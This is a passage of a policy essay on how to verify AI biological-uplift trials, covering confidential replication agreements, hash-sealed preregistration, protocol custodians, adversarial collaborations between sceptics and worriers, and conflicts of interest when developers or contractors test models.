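Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would threaten public safety, its own cybersecurity or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law does exempt unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests,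 which would make it easier for a company to share one voluntarily.

Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The shortage could be worse for uplift trials, because many of the people who understand the trials have worked on them with the developers' money or staff, and somebody will have to decide whether that counts as a financial interest.

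According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It would be hard to demonstrate that an uplift trial is reproducible without letting another team repeat it.

### Clauses for a replication agreement

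No published agreement seems to cover the replication of an uplift trial. A contract written for the purpose might include clauses like these:

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The second team may use the materials only to repeat, reanalyse or assess the named trial. Nobody may train a model on them. |
| Cleared staff | Only people on a named list may read the materials. The first team may object to a name within ten days, and only on security grounds. |
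| Frozen model | The developer keeps the tested version, with its system prompt, filters and tools, until the second team has reported. |
| Publication | The second team may publish a summary that names the trial, the kind of check, the sample size and whether the results agreed. The developer may remove hazardous or confidential details but not the conclusion. |
| Disagreement | If the results differ by more than a margin set in advance, both teams notify a named government body within 14 days. |
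| Disputes | Each team chooses one cleared expert, and those two choose a third. If the panel has not ruled within 30 days, the second team may publish its conclusion. |
| Liability | Each side pays for leaks that it causes, up to an agreed limit. Neither side may sue over a conclusion reached in good faith. |

A confidentiality agreement must let the second team use the data to look for errors that nobody has thought of yet. If Active Site's data had come with permission only to verify the main endpoint, Rodriguez and colleagues could not have re-examined the cloning step.

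The first team should have only a narrow right to object to the replicating team's staff, because a broad right could let it in effect choose its own checkers. Security clearances can take months, and few biologists have one, so a team could start with the unclassified material and have one or two cleared members read the rest.

Keeping a frozen model running costs money and occupies computers the developer could use for other work, so the contract should specify who pays and for how long. It should also cover government interventions like the one that cut off the British institute's access. If a government asks the developer to withhold the model, the deadlines could be paused until access resumes, and the summary could mention the interruption.

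The publication clause could follow Illinois, where the company may redact the audit report but has to explain its redactions. A replication contract could also give the developer 30 days to request redactions and bar it from objecting simply because it dislikes the conclusion. The published summary would contain very little that could help an attacker. For a planning trial, it might report that a second panel regraded 60 plans and agreed that the model gave no material uplift.

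The duty to report disagreement is probably the hardest clause to negotiate. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. This concern is fair, and a badly chosen trigger would make it worse. If the duty applied whenever only one of the two trials found a significant effect, small trials would often trigger it by chance. A better trigger would compare the two estimates directly and apply only if the difference could change a decision about the model's release or safeguards.

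A dispute panel should decide what is safe to publish but need not decide which team is right, because scientific disagreements often take another study to settle. In the meantime, each team could add a short statement of its view to the summary.

Contractors' liability needs a limit because a leaked attack scenario could do more damage than any contractor could pay for. Unlimited liability would exclude small nonprofits and leave the work to large firms that depend on developers for other business. A limit weakens the incentive to be careful, so the contract could also require insurance and security inspections. The team that runs a laboratory should remain responsible for its participants' safety regardless of the limit.

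### Whether confidential checks are worth having

Even a well-drafted agreement could keep outsiders from finding errors. If the developer, the institute and the contractor share an assumption, nobody else can question it. The three parties may also have reasons to keep quiet about a mistake, since the developer wants to release its model, the institute wants continued access, and the contractor wants another contract.

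Recent events in Washington support this objection. The US center has completed dozens of evaluations but no longer publishes its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's consequential outputs entirely on trust in institutions, without evidence they can verify.

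The usual reply is that without a confidential check, there would often be no outside check at all. This is true of many planning trials, because no responsible team would publish them in full. A second team that finds a grading error in such a trial can stop a developer from releasing a model with weak safeguards, even if the public never learns of the error.

The reply is convincing about the developer's own decision, but it does much less to justify public confidence. Suppose second teams confidentially check ten trials, agree with seven and disagree with three. If developers can veto publication, the public may hear only about the seven that agreed and conclude that the trials are more reliable than they are. If the agreements require a public notice whenever a check begins, people will know about all ten and can ask what happened to the three that weren't published.

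A second team can reasonably agree to read documents in a locked room, accept a long list of redactions and wait a month for a security review. If it also gives up the right to publish its conclusion, the developer may still learn something from the replication, but nobody else has much reason to trust the result.

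## Registering a secret protocol in advance

A second team with access to a trial's records also needs to know that the protocol it is reading is the one the first team wrote before it saw any results. In other fields, researchers establish this through preregistration, filing their plan with a public registry before they collect data. *Pre-registration and trial design* (McKenzie, 2025) distinguishes preregistration from two stricter practices. A pre-analysis plan also specifies exactly how the researchers will analyse the data, and a registered report goes through peer review before the study begins.

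Preregistration makes it harder to change an endpoint after seeing the data, or to report only the convenient outcomes. Suppose a trial has five unrelated tasks and AI makes no difference to any of them. Organizers who can choose their endpoint afterwards have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the 5 percent level. If AI instead helps with all five tasks, and the trial has 80 percent power for each, a developer that wants a reassuring result has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one task with no significant uplift.

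Public registries ask for details that can be awkward to publish. The American Economic Association (AEA) runs the main registry for trials in economics, and J-PAL's *Trial registration* lists that registry's mandatory fields, which include the title, dates, primary outcomes, design and sample size. All of this can be public for harmless laboratory tasks, but in a planning trial the outcomes may reveal which stages of an attack the organizers consider most difficult. An entry could also reveal that a developer has an unannounced model.

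Registries offer some secrecy. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *FAQs*, researchers can hide some fields until a trial ends and upload confidential documents that the registry never shares without permission. One entry (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) had a private analysis plan in January and a public one by late August. But few developers would upload an attack scenario to a registry built for economists. A cryptographic commitment lets them keep the document on their own premises and still prove later that they haven't changed it.

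### Sealing a protocol with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files that give the same string.

The team behind the bicycle trial could seal its protocol like this:

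1. It writes the full protocol, including the rule that a repaired wheel must run true to within a millimetre.
2. It adds a long random string to the end of the file.
3. It computes the hash of the whole file.
4. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date, and keeps the file secret.
5. After the trial, it shows the file to a checker, who computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

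*Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) gives the formula:

C = H(v | n)

Here v is the document, n is the random string, H is the hash function and C is the published commitment. If the team had loosened the pass mark to two millimetres after seeing the results, the hashes would not match.

The random string prevents guessing. If the team had hashed only a sentence stating the pass mark, a rival could hash the same sentence with every value from 0.1 to 10 millimetres, in steps of 0.1, and find the match within 100 tries. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on data privacy in transport, compares a commitment to a message in a locked box that the sender has already handed over.

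AI developers already use commitments for hazardous information. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99 percent of the software vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic published commitments to the undisclosed details and promised to release those details once the vulnerabilities were patched.

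Small technical choices can make a hash commitment fail. One AEA RCT Registry (2025) entry identifies an uploaded analysis plan by its MD5 and SHA-1 hashes. Both functions are obsolete for this purpose because researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same hash. A team could use this method to prepare two protocols that match the same commitment. The file also has to stay identical, including its invisible characters. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of an AI model, one check of the stored files failed because Windows had marked the ends of lines differently.

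Redaction causes a similar problem. *ContextEcho* (2026), another AI study, has 15 hashed registration documents, six of which stopped matching their hashes when the researchers replaced the author line for anonymous review. Redacting the attack scenario from a protocol would also break the match, but the team can avoid this by hashing the protocol in sections. If there are six sections, the team adds a separate random string to each, hashes each one, and publishes a single hash of the list of six hashes. Later it can release the sections on the endpoint and the analysis, with their random strings and the other four hashes. Anyone can then rebuild the published hash without seeing the scenario.

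The date has to come from someone else, because a team can type any date into its own document. Many timestamping services certify dates with digital signatures, some of which may no longer be safe. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use. He does not list hash functions among the weakened algorithms, so the main danger for preregistration is a forged signature on a backdated timestamp. A team can reduce this risk by publishing the protocol's hash in several places that keep independent copies.

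### What a matching hash does not prove

A matching hash proves that this exact document existed by the published date, but not that the protocol is any good. Someone competent has to read the protocol to catch flaws such as too few participants or a useless control group, so the team has to trust at least one custodian with it.

A hash does not prove that the team sealed only one protocol. A team could seal five versions, each with a different task as the endpoint, and later reveal only the one that best suits its results. A numbered registry would make this harder by giving each trial one number and listing every hash filed under it. To catch unregistered trials, the registry's staff would need lists from other sources, such as ethics boards' lists of approved trials and developers' lists of outside teams given a safeguards-off model. A developer's in-house trial might appear on neither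 list, so the developer would have to agree to declare it.

Finally, the team may never report the trial. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) looked for the results of hypotheses that economists had preregistered eight or nine years earlier, and found none for 58 percent of them. The remedy is to require the team to report by a fixed date, with a public notice if it misses that date.

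A reporting requirement may not achieve much by itself. *Improving data transparency in clinical trials using blockchain smart contracts* cites research suggesting that more than half of clinical trials had failed to make their methods and results available as US rules required. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues tested ways to get economists to report missing results. An encouraging email with a blank form had no effect on the availability of results. A form that the researchers had already filled in as far as they could raised availability by about six percentage points, and adding an offer of paid help made no further difference. A registry for uplift trials should therefore draft each overdue report itself and ask the trial team to correct it.

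A registry would also need some way to pressure developers to use it. Arnold Ventures' *Pre Analysis Plan Guidance* (2025) makes preregistration a condition of the foundation's grants, and McKenzie notes that the AEA's journals require it for randomized experiments. A developer that pays for its own trial doesn't need a grant or a journal publication, but governments could write registration into their testing agreements, and outside laboratories could refuse to run unregistered trials.

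### The Active Site trial, open and sealed

Hong and colleagues registered their trial on AsPredicted, a preregistration website, before participants began work in June 2025. They registered a separate statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before the analysts learned which participants had access to AI.

They also registered when they would draw their random numbers. The numbers came from a public "beacon" run by the US standards agency NIST, which publishes a new random string about once a minute. Nobody on the team could know in advance what the beacon would publish at the chosen times, so nobody could try several assignments and keep a favourable one. With groups the size of Active Site's, choosing the most favourable of 20 random assignments would typically give the AI group a lead of about 4.5 points on a reasoning test with a standard deviation of 15.

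To check the assignment, an outsider would look up the beacon's values and rerun the team's public program on the same list of participants, in the same order. The team has to fix the list before the chosen minute, or it could reorder the names afterwards. The outsider also has to trust NIST, which could be a problem if a US agency ran the trial. Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator* describes a newer beacon that divides this trust among three independent institutions.

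The team changed its success thresholds three times. On the second day, few people were passing the pipetting test, so the team added a looser standard that let participants move on to other tasks. Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, it reduced the required amount of DNA to what the supplied kits could produce. After the last session, but before unblinding, it lowered the pass mark for virus production. The analysis plan also replaced the statistical test named in the original registration.

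If Hong and colleagues had sealed everything and published only hashes and dates, an outsider could have checked very little of this:

| Step | What an outsider could check | What a custodian could check |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before the start | That a document existed by a certain date | Whether the attendance logs begin later |
| Analysis plan before unblinding | That a second document existed by a certain date | When the analysts received the list of who had AI |
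| Random assignment | Nothing, without the chosen times and the list of participants | Whether the program gives the same groups |
| Changes to thresholds | That the team filed a new version | What changed, and the results under both versions |
| Change of statistical test | That the team filed a new version | The results of both tests |

A new hash filed after the last session would look suspicious, even if the team had a sensible reason for changing the protocol. A short public log of changes would help. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of AI agents, lists the date and hash of each registration with a brief note on any deviation, such as a "parsing fix before any generation". An uplift team could report that it had lowered one pass mark before unblinding, without naming the task.

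The custodian should compare these dates with access logs. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) reports that the Open Science Framework, another registration site, approved one of the study's registrations only after the researchers had accessed the data. The researchers disclosed this and had kept a log of every access. Without such a log, a reader who saw only the approval date could not tell whether approval or access came first.

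### Choosing a custodian

Depositing a document with a third party who releases it under agreed conditions is called escrow. The custodian of an uplift protocol needs to be independent of the developer, cleared to read the hazardous parts, and able to recognize a bad trial. No obvious candidate does well on all of these:

| Custodian | Independence | Clearance | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Fairly good, but it often depends on developers for access | Good | Good, if it runs trials itself |
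| University | Good, unless developers fund the work | Rare | Good on trial design, variable on weapons risk |
| Industry body | Weak, because developers pay for it | Limited, though it may have confidentiality agreements | Good on AI models and earlier trials |
| Journal | Good | Very rare | Good at peer review, with few specialists in uplift |

The Active Site trial shows why an industry body would be an uncomfortable choice of custodian. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. But if the Forum were custodian, it would have to decide whether its own members had broken their promises.

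A university and a government institute could split the work. The university could run the registry of trial numbers, dates and hashes, since running it requires no security clearance, while the institute held the protocols. Under the Frontier Model Forum's disclosure tiers, the registry would be public and the protocols would stay within trusted networks. The escrow agreement could let a second team read a protocol after signing a confidentiality agreement. If the first team missed its reporting deadline, the institute could announce that the trial had taken place and release the protocol to other cleared reviewers.

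This arrangement would not suit the government institute's own trials. A university with cleared staff, or another country's institute, would have to hold the protocols for those trials.

### Peer review before the data exist

In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as reviewers later confirm that the researchers followed the plan.

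A custodian could run the same process in private. Two or three cleared reviewers, including a statistician and a biologist, would read the draft protocol and send objections. After the team revised it, the custodian would publish a hash of the final version and a short statement that the reviewers had approved the design. The custodian could also promise to publish a summary of the conclusion whichever way it went, though it could not promise to publish hazardous results.

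Review at this stage can correct errors that nobody can fix afterwards. For example, a reviewer could have asked Amazon to add a group that revised its plans without AI. Reviewers of Active Site's protocol might have questioned its optimistic assumptions about success rates and asked for a longer pilot.

A team can also register its secret protocol in two stages, before and after a pilot, so that it can use the pilot's results in the second. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), a machine-learning paper, registered its data and selection rules before a pilot, and its remaining settings between the pilot and the main test. Both registrations stayed private until the paper appeared. An uplift team could register the tasks and endpoint first, then the sample size once the pilot showed how many people succeeded without AI.

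*PeQES* (2021) describes an even stricter arrangement for surveys. An ethics board approves and signs the study design. A secure platform then collects the encrypted answers and runs the signed analysis only once. This would stop an uplift team from trying several analyses and keeping the best. But the platform would also have run the z-test that Active Site's team had good reason to drop. To avoid this, the signed analysis would need a backup rule, such as switching to Fisher's exact test if successes fell below a stated number.

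The main practical objection is that review could delay a model's release. Reviewers could approve a standard protocol once, and the developer could add a short sealed annex for each model. The reviewers would need to read only the annex, unless the developer had changed the task or the participants.

### Whether registration changes reported results

Evidence from other fields suggests that registration makes trials less likely to report a benefit, though none of it comes from uplift trials. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Medical care changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

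Anne Scheel and colleagues made a similar comparison in psychology in 2021. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96 percent of ordinary papers and 44 percent of registered reports. Researchers may choose the registered format for riskier ideas, and many of the registered reports were replications, but these factors alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found null results for 64 percent of the preregistered economics hypotheses that had results available. They had no matching group of unregistered trials, so this figure cannot show that registration caused the high share. It does show that researchers who report results will report null ones.

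Registration could increase the share of trials that report uplift, because developers may prefer null results. Such an increase would not necessarily mean that the models had become more dangerous.

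## Joint trials by teams that disagree about the risk

Registering a protocol stops a team from quietly changing its predictions, but people who expected a different result can still reject the trial. They may say it tested the wrong participants or an outdated model. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree run the study together, so they have to raise such objections before they see the results. Each side states what result would change its mind, and the two agree on a design and an arbiter. Both register predictions and sign the report.

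### Where the procedure comes from

The best-known early example of such a joint trial concerned a dispute about probability, described by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They believed the method was new, but in an *Erratum* later that year they apologized to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had adopted a similar procedure in 1988 for a dispute about goal-setting.

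Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how well Linda resembled each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error, since "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group. He proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman predicted it would remain, and Barbara Mellers collected the data as arbiter.

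Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, the average was 25 for bank tellers and 40 for Hertwig's phrase, as Kahneman expected. Each man could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the other occupation that students had judged alongside bank tellers, and the error vanished, with averages of 21 and 22. Kahneman added several other occupations, and the error returned, with averages of 14 and 23.

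Both men kept their theories, but each accepted a limit to his own. Nobody had foreseen how much the extra occupations would matter. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

Mellers and colleagues advise, from experience, that each side say beforehand how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect, and that the arbiter write this down. Everyone should assume the first study will be inconclusive and let each side propose another. The arbiter should control the data and be allowed to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. If the sides still disagree at the end, each should write its own discussion, at a length fixed in advance.

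### The dispute over hands-on skill

The main dispute in biology is how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds beginners back. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. The planning trials of the time had found no significant uplift over the internet, and finding information is only an early step. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill that, by some estimates, only about 30,000 people worldwide have. Peppin and colleagues want studies to cover the whole chain from idea to harm, instead of testing only a model's knowledge.

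Their evidence on planning comes from the GPT-4 era, and later trials have found substantial uplift on written tasks. Their argument about the remaining steps is harder to dismiss. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, supports it with a Soviet example. A plant in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon, yet its staff took five years to produce the weapon. They needed help on site from scientists at the original institute, and then took three more years to adapt the process to the plant. She adds that a beginner cannot tell when an AI model is wrong, and would struggle to use even error-free instructions.

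Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio think this barrier is overstated. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that are quick to learn and skills that are slow to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. Trials with older models may also understate the risk, since newer models avoid several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

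The two sides partly mean different things by tacit knowledge. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes between muscle memory, tricks that nobody has written down but somebody could, and knowledge spread across several specialists. He expected AI to help little with muscle memory but to make the other two easier to acquire. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but argues that much of it belongs to teams and organizations and disappears when they break up.

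Each side can cite a result from the Active Site trial. Without AI or instruction, 55 percent of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells. That fits SecureBio's view of basic skills. But only about 7 percent finished all three core tasks in eight weeks, even with every supply provided, which fits the sceptics' view of a complete workflow.

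Others would rather test experts. In the interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that researchers have focused on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. He sees more danger in people with some training. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also worried more about sophisticated actors than novices. People with training can spot a model's errors and ask better questions, so uplift could appear among them first. METR warns that trials with experts will be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the research is new.

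### What people expected from the Active Site trial

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. The ratios in this table come from dividing the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
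|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and the virologists least accurately, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. However, the virologists' forecasts implied the smallest benefit from AI.

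The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. At a success rate of 27 percent, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, but only four did. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, the chance of so few finishing was less than 1 percent. But the trial did not rule out the forecast ratios between the two groups' success rates, because its confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, includes all three. Someone who had expected AI to double the success rate could still believe that it does, and that the tasks were just harder than expected for everyone.

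People therefore drew different lessons from the same result, with some blaming a lack of tacit knowledge and others blaming the models. Active Site was somewhat confident that there was no large effect, but pointed out that the AI group did better on most of the individual steps.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

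That change is small compared with the original disagreement, when the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The people who predicted the trial most accurately were only slightly less worried than the rest, with a median of 0.18 percent. Most of the disagreement about risk must therefore come from something other than how well novices do in a laboratory.

With a joint design, the sides could have agreed before the trial began whether their predictions concerned success rates or the ratio between them, and what they would conclude if hardly anyone finished. They could also have agreed to count a failure against the model if a participant followed its advice and chose the wrong DNA, and as a lack of skill if the choice was right but the bench work failed. Rodriguez and colleagues had to reconstruct this distinction from notebooks more than a year later.

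An arbiter's written record of who expected what would also have helped. Hong and colleagues write that the control group succeeded at cell culture much more often than anticipated, and they treat this as a challenge to the idea that the task is hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But their own sample-size calculation had assumed a success rate of 53 percent, almost exactly what happened. They may have been referring to other people's expectations, and the record would have shown whose they were.

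The trial had some outside scrutiny from an advisory board that included Kathleen Vogel, a scholar known for her work on tacit knowledge in weapons programmes. But advising on a design doesn't commit anyone to a prediction, and nobody on either side had promised to change their mind.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium tested two rival theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with an important role for the prefrontal cortex at the front. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments, and a theory-neutral group ran the project. The consortium published its plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol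 for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), two years before the main results.

Those results appeared in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Independent laboratories used three techniques, each with different participants, to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The criteria for passing and failing were fixed in advance. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction fully held up. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but there was none. Integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, which was also missing.

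The consortium declined to name a winner. Leading supporters of both theories signed the paper, but each camp kept its own interpretation, and supporters of integrated information theory counted two of their three predictions as confirmed. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan new experiments to test the two theories in non-human primates and mice. Supporters of both are again among the authors.

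The design provided a check on its measurements that would be worth copying. The same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, so workspace theorists could not easily blame the missing burst on insensitive equipment. An uplift trial could include a short written test on which both sides expect AI to help. If the AI group did no better on that test, something would be wrong with the trial. If it did better on the test but not at the bench, nobody could claim that participants had ignored the model.

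### Sceptics and worriers about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in general, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent.

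The groups read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They concentrated on questions that events would answer by 2030. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. According to Best of AI's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of a Vox article, the remaining disagreement was mostly about the long-term future and which side had the burden of proof.

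This debate included no experiment, so it gave participants no new data. The survey about the Active Site trial did better, since 40 percent of those who answered twice lowered their estimates after seeing a real result. Still, a laboratory trial cannot close a 200-fold disagreement about risk, when forecasters associated even a fivefold uplift with only a doubling of outbreak risk. Sides planning a joint uplift trial should aim to agree on how AI affects people's laboratory work, not on the probability of a catastrophe.

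### A design for an uplift trial

The three camps would probably ask for quite different trials:

| | Sceptics | SecureBio's side | Those who would test experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Beginners with no mentor | Beginners with months of practice using AI | Biologists who lack some of the necessary skills |
| Model | One that people can actually get | The newest, with safeguards off | The newest, with specialist biology tools |
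| Endpoint | A complete harmless workflow, including setting up the laboratory | Each step, with the cause of every failure | Time and errors on a difficult task |
| Would change their mind | Many more beginners finishing with AI | Little benefit even from correct advice | Experts gaining no more than beginners |

Some of these demands are compatible. A trial can record every step and still use the complete workflow as its main endpoint. It can also use the newest model with safeguards off, provided the report says that ordinary users would get less help. If the sceptics insist on also testing the public version, the trial needs a separate group for it, because combining the two would obscure the effect of each.

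Experts need a separate part of the trial. Because they differ so much from one another, each could do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half of them could start with AI. The organizers could then learn something from 30 biologists instead of needing several hundred.

The dispute over tacit knowledge calls for a group of beginners who have no AI but can exchange written messages with an experienced biologist, who would answer as a nearly perfect model might. No published uplift trial seems to have included such a group. These beginners should do little better than people with only the internet if hands-on skill is the main barrier, and much better if poor advice is.

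In Active Site's cloning task, 18 percent of the control group succeeded. Suppose the sceptics predict that 25 percent would succeed with written help from a biologist, and SecureBio's side predicts 50 percent. If 75 people received that help, the result would be closer to the wrong prediction at most about 2 percent of the time, whichever prediction was correct. A trial that compared AI with the internet would need far more people to detect a modest uplift. The result of the trial with a biologist's help would also stay useful after the next model came out, because it would estimate how much good written advice can achieve, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

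A biologist is an imperfect substitute for a model. A model can answer at any hour and may know more than a single biologist does, but a biologist may be better at guessing what a confused beginner has done wrong. The organizers would also have to pay a rota of biologists for eight weeks. Another group could get a week of hands-on lessons but no AI, so that the sides could compare the value of practice with that of advice.

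### Choosing an arbiter for secret work

An arbiter has to settle arguments over the design, hold the data and, if necessary, publish without one side's consent. For a trial with harmless tasks, both sides could accept a statistician who runs medical trials and has no stake in AI. Only access to the model would need to be confidential.

A planning trial based on intelligence is much harder. The arbiter would need a security clearance, and many people who have one work for the agencies and contractors that already run these trials. Academic sceptics without clearance would have to accept rulings based on a scenario they had never read. Even developers lack some of this information. Transformer quotes Anthropic as saying that restricted access limits its understanding of the people who might attempt an attack.

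Two arbiters could share the work. A cleared biologist whom both sides accept would judge whether the scenario was realistic, and an uncleared statistician would hold the predictions and coded results. The sceptics could nominate a cleared person of their own to read the scenario, though they might have very few to choose from. Each side could seal its predictions until the trial ended, so that neither would adjust its predictions to the other's.

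The contract would have to let the arbiter publish both sides' predictions and whether the result matched them, whatever else the developer redacts. No single developer should pay the arbiter's whole fee, because developers have a commercial interest in the result.

### Compromise and hindsight

Critics of joint designs worry that a compromise may not test anyone's view. If one camp wants complete beginners and another wants trained biologists, the organizers might settle on third-year students with one laboratory course. The first camp would learn little about beginners from a negative result, and the second could say that the students knew too little to use the model well. The organizers would do better to run a separate, smaller group for each camp and let that camp approve it, even though smaller groups reduce statistical power.

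The original protocol deals with this by letting each side run its own experiment after the first. That was easy when the participants were students filling in a questionnaire, but few organizations could pay for three trials at Active Site's price of $1.9 million each. A cheaper version would be one large trial, followed by a few weeks in which each side could test its explanation on a single task, with new participants in the same laboratory.

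The other worry is that people will explain away results they dislike, and the precedents support it. Hertwig and Kahneman wrote separate interpretations, both camps in the consciousness dispute kept their theories, and the two groups debating AI risk barely changed their views. Mellers and colleagues answer that they measured success by surprising results and new testable hypotheses, which they got, rather than by agreement.

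A government deciding on safeguards doesn't need the two sides to agree. If the sceptics had predicted 25 percent in the cloning task and the result was 48 percent, they could still argue that cloning is unusually easy to explain in writing. But they would have to make that argument in the same report as their original prediction, and officials could judge whether it sounded like an excuse.

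## Conflicts of interest when developers test rivals' models

Both sides in an adversarial collaboration have their reputations at stake. A developer that tests a competitor's model also has money at stake, which can bias its result in either direction.

### Who gains from which result

| Tester | Reasons to find high uplift | Reasons to find low uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, own model | Shows that the model is capable and the company cautious | Faster release, cheaper safeguards |
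| Developer, rival's model | Delays a competitor | Avoids retaliation, and a standard its own models would have to meet |
| Contractor | More demand for testing | Repeat business |
| Government institute | A larger budget, or a case against a foreign product | Continued access, or a model its own government wants to use |

If a developer publicly calls for stricter safeguards because a rival's model doubles novices' success, it will struggle to object when the rival finds the same about the developer's model. Two companies that expect to test each other every year therefore have good reason to be lenient.

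The developer's motive also depends on how the trial uses the rival's model. If the developer gives that model to the comparison group, as Reflection AI did, it benefits when the model helps people a lot, because its own model then appears to add less uplift.

Contractors often have other business with the companies they test. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside team with access comparable to an employee's (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Deloitte, which graded the attack plans in the Claude Opus 4 trial, agreed later in 2025 to offer Claude to its 470,000 staff. Neither deal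 shows that anyone softened a result, but a partner at either firm would know that a harsh report might damage the firm's business with Anthropic.

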